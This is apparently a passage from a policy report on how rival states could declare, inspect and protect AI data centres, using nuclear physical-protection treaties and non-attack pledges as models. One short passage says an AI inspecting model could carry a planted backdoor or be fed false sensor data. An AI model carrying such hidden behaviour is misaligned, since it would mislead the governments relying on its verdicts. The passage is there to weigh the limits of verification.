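Nearly every owner would keep foreign inspectors away from its chips, so a rival learns almost nothing from a refusal. The rival learns more by asking to see something few peaceful owners would mind showing, such as a fuel tank. In the 1990s, American officials made the mistake of demanding the access in Iraq that Saddam Hussein was most likely to refuse whether or not he had weapons, and then treating his refusal as proof that he had them.

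The declaration fails against a government that dashes from a lightly protected site, or one that disconnects its network without the promised 30 days' notice, because the cluster is already offline when the promise is broken. Inspectors can more easily detect the staging rooms and trained staff needed to work offline, but only if they visit after these are in place and before the dash.

### If the declaring state fears an attack

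An honest owner may reasonably worry that declarations and inspections would give rivals a target list. Supporters of MAIM want rivals to be able to sabotage AI sites, and a visit that reassures a rival could also improve its plans for sabotage. The site's location is hardly secret, since Epoch AI publishes the locations of dozens of AI sites, but an attacker would still lack detail. A visitor who walked past a weak point like the one Harris and Harris describe could learn more than a year of satellite images would show.

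The sample is meant to avoid this by giving ceilings instead of quantities, as with the cap on fuel. Visitors could measure the outside of a tank without seeing its pipes or valves, and managed access would let the owner cover transformers and control panels. A commander might still object to declaring the type of air defense, because an attacker who knew it could bring something the system can't shoot down. The owner could state the class of weapon the system is meant to stop, such as small drones, and leave out the system's model.

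Coe and Vaynman expect a closed state to find inspections more dangerous than an open state does, because visitors may learn things that an open state would already have published. During the Cold War, the United States favored inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. China would probably be in the Soviet position on AI today. American companies file permits and announce their campuses, so Beijing would learn less from an American declaration than Washington would from a Chinese one. Washington might therefore have to offer more than its own declaration, perhaps additional visits to its sites or a promise not to attack declared ones. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites under such a promise for decades.

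A third party could inspect the site and report only whether it matches its declaration. In principle this removes the trade-off between transparency and security, as Coe and Vaynman note, but each side has to trust the third party to report violations and keep out spies. American intelligence infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, which gives states reason to doubt that it could.

### Proposals for inspecting AI sites

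Current inspection proposals mostly concern what the chips are doing, not how the owner protects them. They range from a brief look at a few racks to permanent supervision of the whole site.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends trial inspections of only the largest clusters, perhaps limited to randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. It treats trade secrets as the main obstacle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would add the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, which at a data center would help rule out hidden rooms containing undeclared computers. The same check could confirm a building's depth and roof thickness, so it is the easiest of these proposals to adapt to protection.

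*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty that goes much further. Monitors could limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a cluster could serve customers but not train large models. If the monitors could not be sure what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. The draft allows different methods for sites that are sensitive for national security. According to the draft, instruments at the perimeter could pick up clues from power, heat and network traffic.

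If such controls let a rival confirm that a buried cluster could not train better models, the cluster would resemble a missile silo more than a missile shield, and its owner could protect it as heavily as it liked without alarming the rival. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the methods are not ready, but they argue that people on site can often substitute for the missing technology. This replaces the technical problem with a trade-off between verification and security, since a fearful government wants to keep outsiders off the site.

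Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted inspection could avoid this problem. An AI system would act as a third-party inspector, examining a project and confirming that it kept to declared limits without showing anyone its code. Both governments might examine the inspecting model in advance, run it on a computer that never leaves the site so that it takes no record of the site away, and allow it to send out only one of three answers: yes, no or can't tell. Such a short answer could not contain model weights, drawings or the location of an electrical transformer.

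The trust problem would remain, because whoever builds the inspecting model might plant a backdoor in it, and the owner might feed it false plans or sensor readings. Nobody can yet check a large model for hidden behavior as reliably as engineers can check a neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz argue more generally that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. This is a strong objection to using AI to judge what another AI is for, but a weaker one to using it for a narrow task such as comparing a building with its blueprints, because human inspectors could repeat a sample of the measurements. Arnold's complaint that the tools don't yet exist still applies.

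### The skeptics' case

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think verification against a hostile government is almost impossible, and quite impossible for AI. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would find nothing different in the building. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument, from a conversation with one of them.)

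This argument is hard to rebut when applied to inspecting the *use* of AI, and Vaynman and Volpe reach much the same conclusion by different reasoning. It has less force against declarations of protection, because a tunnel or a tank farm can't quickly become something else.

Their other arguments apply to any agreement. They say American courts and agencies would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party could let its own companies ignore the rules. They cite Germany, which openly violated the Treaty of Versailles without anyone enforcing it. They add that arms control left the United States knowing less about the weapons it was supposed to limit, while a cheating adversary kept learning. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, traces the failures to politics and argues that no procedure will help because China and Russia don't want stability as Washington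 defines it.

Russia's conduct under the Vienna Document supports them. Russia used the document's loopholes, ignored questions, and withheld its data while claiming to respect the document. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Anyone proposing a new declaration has to explain why it would fare better than these agreements.

The best reply to the skeptics is that a declaration should put the honest side at little risk if the other side cheats. An American owner that gives notice of digging and caps its fuel at three days has not exposed itself to a Chinese breakout, and could drop both promises if China broke its own. Banning bunkers or air defense would be much riskier. The skeptics also compare declarations with complete verification, when the realistic alternative is a rival guessing from photographs. But if they are right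 that Beijing would sign only to gain an advantage, American officials would learn little from a Chinese declaration and might relax when they shouldn't. That danger is greatest for the network measures, where a false statement would be hardest to detect.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for binding limits on AI while governments are still working out their strategies. They think confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation without agreed cuts, could start sooner. The sample declaration consists mostly of such measures, and a single state could publish its own without waiting for a treaty.

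Two friendly governments, such as Britain and the United States, could test declarations and inspections first. Each country would declare one data center, and the owner would secretly include a few false statements, such as an extra fuel tank or a basement missing from the plans. Visiting teams would look for them under the agreed rules. Separate military planners would then design an attack on each site, once using only public images and once with the visitors' notes. If the visitors found most of the false statements and their notes barely improved the attack plans, even a nervous government would have good reason to accept such visits. If the notes made the attack much easier, declarations would have to leave out the inside of the site and cover only what satellites can check, which is excavation, construction and fuel storage.

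## Rules for protecting nuclear material as a model for AI sites

Nuclear power stations have armed guards, double fences and vetted staff, yet neighboring countries seldom see these as signs of an aggressive plan, partly because governments have agreed on rules that require such protection. If similar rules required strict security at every AI lab, a rival would learn little about a lab's intentions from its guards. But the nuclear rules cover only some kinds of protection, and much of the reassurance comes from separate agreements.

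### How the nuclear rules work

Governments adopted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 1979 and began signing it in 1980. It mostly concerned material moving between countries. In 2005 they amended it to cover nuclear facilities and material used for peaceful purposes within each country, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006). Talks on the amendment began in 1999, and it took effect only in 2016.

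Each state that joins the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material must protect nuclear material from theft, search for anything that goes missing, guard its facilities against sabotage, and limit the harm from radiation if sabotage succeeds. It must also pass the necessary laws and appoint a regulator independent of the bodies promoting nuclear power. Plant operators are mainly responsible for carrying out the measures. The state's own inspectors check the guards, and no foreign government has a right to.

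The amended treaty also contains twelve principles, which the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019) reproduces. Under these principles, states should base protection on their current evaluation of the threat and grade it by how attractive the material is and how much harm its theft or sabotage could do. They should use several layers of defense and keep secret any details that would help an attacker.

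The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), known by its document number, INFCIRC/225, gives more practical advice. Sandia National Laboratories (2012), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described it as having been the de facto international standard since 1975. The recommendations aren't binding on their own, but some countries that export nuclear material write them into their supply agreements. The United States could attach security rules to exports of advanced chips in the same way.

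The Convention and INFCIRC/225 sort material into three categories. The table gives the thresholds for fresh material and the minimum protection the Convention requires for storage during an international shipment.

| Category | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium | Minimum protection in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | As for Category II, but only vetted people may enter, and the guards are in close contact with armed help |
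| II | Over 500 g | Over 1 kg | Constant watch by guards or sensors, a barrier, few entrances |
| III | Over 15 g | Over 15 g | Controlled access |

Each government also estimates how many people might attack, what weapons and tools they would have, and how much help they could get from insiders. For the most dangerous material, it turns these estimates into a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant's protection must be able to defeat. American regulators test this protection at nuclear power plants at least every three years by staging mock attacks.

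A government can invite a team of foreign experts to advise it through the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) says that more than 60 countries have hosted these voluntary, confidential missions since 1996. The IAEA also keeps a database of over 500 good practices, but only government-designated officials can read it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a recent mission to Bangladesh included both Russian and American experts, so governments hostile to each other can cooperate on protecting a third country's power station.

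### Thieves and saboteurs, not armies

The Amendment leaves the conduct of armed forces during armed conflict to the laws of war. It also excludes material kept for military purposes and facilities that contain it. Under another clause, nothing in the treaty authorizes force against peaceful nuclear sites. A government can therefore cite the treaty to justify guards and fences at a power station, but not to justify burying the station or surrounding it with missile interceptors.

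American law makes the same distinction more sharply. In the 1960s a Florida resident argued that the planned Turkey Point reactors should be able to survive an attack because they were within easy reach of Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission ruled in 1967 that reactor owners need not design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, because defending the country was the military's job. If AI companies followed this division of labor, a bunker would stand out because no company would need one for ordinary security.

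The treaty also defines sabotage narrowly, as a deliberate act that could endanger people through radiation. A computer worm that slowed a country's centrifuges would count only if it risked such harm. An AI rule written the same way might cover sabotage that endangers the public, such as planting a backdoor in a model that runs a power grid. It would not cover a rival merely spoiling a training run. Supporters of MAIM could accept that rule more easily than a general ban on sabotage.

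Drones are making terrorist and military threats harder to tell apart. The 2011 recommendations already discuss attacks launched from a distance, and the IAEA (2025) reported a new research project on uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and boats, including countermeasures against them. Jammers may therefore become as common at reactors as cameras. That would make drone defenses at AI sites look less suspicious, but not deep burial or ballistic missile defenses.

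### Why nuclear guards alarm so few governments

Guards who protect plutonium from thieves could also help a government that wanted to turn it into bombs. To address that suspicion, the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires separate inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons let IAEA inspectors measure their nuclear material, compare it with the records, and monitor it with seals and cameras between visits. Neighboring countries can tolerate secret guard plans because inspectors they can trust check the material being guarded.

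Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is the closest nuclear parallel to a buried AI site. Iran disclosed it in September 2009, shortly before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it. Iran told the IAEA that it had built the plant inside a mountain so that enrichment could continue if someone attacked its main plant at Natanz. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which American officials thought was too few to fuel a power station and about the right number to make material for bombs. Its secrecy and size alarmed them, as well as its depth.

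Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium at its underground Fordow plant for 15 years, and inspectors could check that it complied. Iran did not have to fill in the tunnels. Governments that had feared the bunker accepted it once the deal limited what Iran could do there. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow, and the United States bombed the plant in June 2025.

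The attacks also disrupted inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. In September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access impossible. A state that bombed a rival's AI site should expect to lose any right to visit the sites that survived.

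The nuclear comparison works less well for the United States, Russia and China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes them as nuclear powers, so inspectors do not have to certify that their nuclear material is for peaceful use. Other governments ignore the guards at an American warhead plant because they already know what the plant is for, and their own deterrents don't depend on breaking into it. On AI, the United States and China are more like two countries without nuclear weapons, each unsure whether the other is about to get them.

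If AI sites were inspected as nuclear sites are, China would need to learn from the inspections whether an American cluster was on the way to a decisive lead, and the United States would need to learn the same about Chinese clusters. That is much harder than checking whether plutonium is missing. Few of the inspection tools proposed for AI are ready. Until they are, a rule that made strict security normal would give labs an ordinary reason to have guards, but rival governments still could not verify what the labs were doing.

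### Promises not to attack

Another group of rules protects nuclear sites from military attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids attacks on nuclear power stations if they could release radiation that would cause severe civilian losses. The protection can lapse if a station's electricity regularly, significantly and directly supports military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. China and Russia are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not.

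The Protocol also allows a government to install defensive weapons at a nuclear power station, and forbids an enemy to attack them, as long as the weapons can only repel attacks on the station and are used only for that. A short-range interceptor beside a reactor would probably qualify, while a long-range battery that could also cover an air base would not. The same test would suit an AI site because it depends on a weapon's reach rather than the owner's reasons for buying it. A rival might still dislike a purely defensive interceptor, however, if it protected a site attempting a breakout.

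The reason for the ban does not carry over to AI, because bombing a data center releases no radiation. A model for AI sites would have to come from an agreement based on mutual interest, such as the one India and Pakistan signed in December 1988, after years of rumors that India might bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Each promised not to damage the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. The agreement covers enrichment plants as well as reactors, so it protects some of the sites that each side had most reason to fear.

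Every January 1 since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations and the locations of those sites (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The 35th consecutive exchange took place in January 2026, only months after the two countries fought in May 2025 (NE Herald). But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that each has questioned whether the other's list is complete. India has also proposed protecting civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has repeatedly rejected the proposal.

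Doubts about the lists are unsurprising, because a listed site gains a promise of safety but loses any secrecy it had. Suppose a state has 20 AI sites and thinks its rival has already found 15 of them. It loses nothing by listing those 15, but it would list the other five only if it trusted the rival's promise more than its own ability to hide them. Such lists therefore mostly confirm what each side already knows. They are still useful, because a state would have to explain any large site later found outside its list.

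An AI version of the India-Pakistan agreement would create a problem that those two countries do not have. A state planning a breakout could list its main training cluster and carry out the dash while its rival was bound not to attack. Supporters of MAIM would therefore reject an unconditional pledge. The promise could instead cover only listed sites that accept inspection. This has some precedent in nuclear diplomacy. Press TV's *15 nations reject attacks, threats against safeguarded nuclear facilities* (2026) reports that Iran, China, Russia and 12 other countries want protection for peaceful facilities under IAEA safeguards. Press TV is Iranian state media, and Iran has an obvious interest in such a statement.

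Since June 2025 Israel and the United States have bombed Iranian enrichment plants, and in March 2026 a strike destroyed a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr power reactor, according to UN Geneva (2026). The IAEA (2026) had already issued resolutions saying that armed attacks on nuclear facilities should never take place. *The fraying norm keeping nuclear reactors off-limits* (Hendrix, 2026) is right that the norm against such attacks is weakening. India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities has lasted better, perhaps because each country could retaliate in kind. The United States and China could also retaliate in kind against attacks on their AI sites.

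### What an AI version might look like

Nobody appears to have published a complete AI counterpart to the nuclear protection rules. The sketch below grades model weights by what a thief could do with them and describes the attackers that an owner should be able to stop. Its numbers are only illustrative.

| Category | Model weights | Attackers to stop | Minimum protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Could greatly help terrorists make a biological weapon or disable a power grid | A group with 20 skilled hackers, two insiders and small drones | Hardware limit on outgoing data, two-person rule, weights kept at a few declared sites, drone jammers |
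| II | Better than any public model, but without such dangerous abilities | A criminal gang with one insider | Guards, vetting, access only through restricted software |
| III | No better than models that anyone can download | Ordinary thieves | Normal business precautions |

Protection for Category I would correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale. A government could demand more of its own labs and could add a threat from a third country to its national assessment, as the United Arab Emirates would. But it would have to tell the other members why it was going beyond the common standard.

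Governments would have to publish part of the threat description for it to reassure anyone. American nuclear regulators publish the general abilities of the attackers that plants must stop but keep the details secret. AI regulators could likewise announce that a site can stop small drones, for example, without saying how many.

The table shows how a standard might change what a rival infers. It uses invented numbers and assumes that the rival initially sees a 10% chance that a site is meant for a breakout.

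| What the rival sees | Breakout sites with it | Ordinary sites with it | Chance of a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict vetting and two-person rules, no standard | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| The same measures, when a standard requires them | 100% | 95% | 10.5% |
| Deep bunker, no standard | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Deep bunker, when the standard leaves burial out | 60% | 5% | 57% |

Under the standard, strict vetting is no better evidence of an owner's intentions than ordinary guards are. The standard also makes a bunker more alarming, assuming that some peaceful owners would stop building one if they had to justify it to other governments. A standard could therefore do more harm than good for an owner with a real but secret reason to fear an attack.

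The standard would also leave the MAIM objection unanswered. If both superpowers adopted it, each would trust the other's motives a little more but be less able to interrupt the other's breakout.

### Objections to the comparison

Private ownership of most leading AI sites is a weaker objection to this model than it seems, because companies also own many nuclear power stations and the treaty expects operators to carry out most of the protection. But a company needs a license to run a reactor, which a regulator can take away, while few countries require a license to train a model. Buyers of advanced chips might accept security rules as a condition of sale, but that would give the country supplying the chips a great deal of power over the rules.

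Weights are a harder problem because a thief can copy them. A careful inventory will show that 5 kilograms of uranium have been stolen, but copying a 2-terabyte file leaves nothing missing. The treaty also obliges states to help one another recover stolen nuclear material, but nobody could be confident of having recovered every copy of stolen weights. For AI, states could promise to warn each other quickly of a theft, so that others have time to prepare for misuse of the model.

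Nuclear rules are easier to apply to chips than to model weights, because governments can count chips and would notice if any were taken. A country might keep an inventory of its advanced chips, as it does of its plutonium, and protect the weights under rules like those in the sketch. A large cluster missing from the inventory would also be a warning sign about the country's intent.

AI also has no agreed dangerous quantity. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough that a state might be able to make a bomb, and inspectors plan their work around these amounts. A similar limit on computing power would have to fall over time because, unlike plutonium's critical mass, the computing needed to build a given model shrinks as algorithms improve. If developers became three times as efficient every year, a limit of 100 units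 would have to fall to about 11 after two years to block the same model.

The sketch grades models on what they can do instead of counting computation. Testers would then have to agree on how much help counts as great help, and they could reach different answers about the same model. A model's category would also keep changing, because protecting its weights would achieve little once an equally capable model was free to download. A Category I model might drop to Category III within a year or two.

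The most serious objection to this model is that rivals may want to steal one another's weights. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States paid for fences, sensors and better vaults at Russian nuclear sites, and in 2016 it and China opened a nuclear security training center in Beijing. Neither Russia nor China needed to steal American plutonium, and all three governments feared that terrorists would get some. A country that is behind in AI has much more to gain from its rival's weights, so it has less reason to help protect them.

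A common standard could therefore cover terrorists and criminals but not spies. However, foreign intelligence services are among the thieves that leading labs have most reason to fear, and an honest lab would often have to exceed the standard to keep them out. Its rivals would then see unexplained extra security, which the standard was supposed to prevent. Governments could instead agree that protection against spies is normal, as they already do for embassies. The 1961 Vienna Convention requires host governments to respect an embassy's locked doors, coded messages and sealed bags, even though many of them spy on embassies whenever they can.

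### Existing commitments

Existing commitments are modest and concern theft. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to safeguard unreleased weights. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and G42, which now leads the Abu Dhabi campus. The promise is voluntary and sets no levels of protection, but American, Chinese and Emirati firms were able to agree on the same wording about protecting weights.

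The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, developers state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This statement resembles a nuclear threat assessment, except that each company writes its own. Current American standards for AI data centers are also more detailed than the Seoul promise, but no agreement obliges other countries to adopt them.

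Of the proposals for AI, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues comes closest to the nuclear model, because it would have the great powers track advanced chips as they track fissile material. The MIRI draft treaty provides for inspections to determine intent, but it aims to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. None of these proposals combines graded protection against theft with a separate check on what the protected site is for, the combination that makes guards at nuclear sites look harmless.

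American and Chinese experts could start by drafting a joint description of the terrorist groups and criminals that might attack an AI site. If they agreed within a few months, a common standard against thieves would look realistic. If the talks broke down over whether to include spies, governments would know that the nuclear model fails at its most important point. A joint team could also make an advisory visit to a data center in a country that isn't competing for the lead in AI, as Russians and Americans did at the power station in Bangladesh.

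Researchers could test whether a standard makes strong security look normal. They could show former officials from several countries the same description of a heavily guarded AI site, and tell only half of them that an international standard required the guards. If both halves were equally suspicious, the standard would provide little reassurance. A second test could add a bunker that the standard did not cover, to see whether it alarmed the officials who had been told about the standard more than those who had not.
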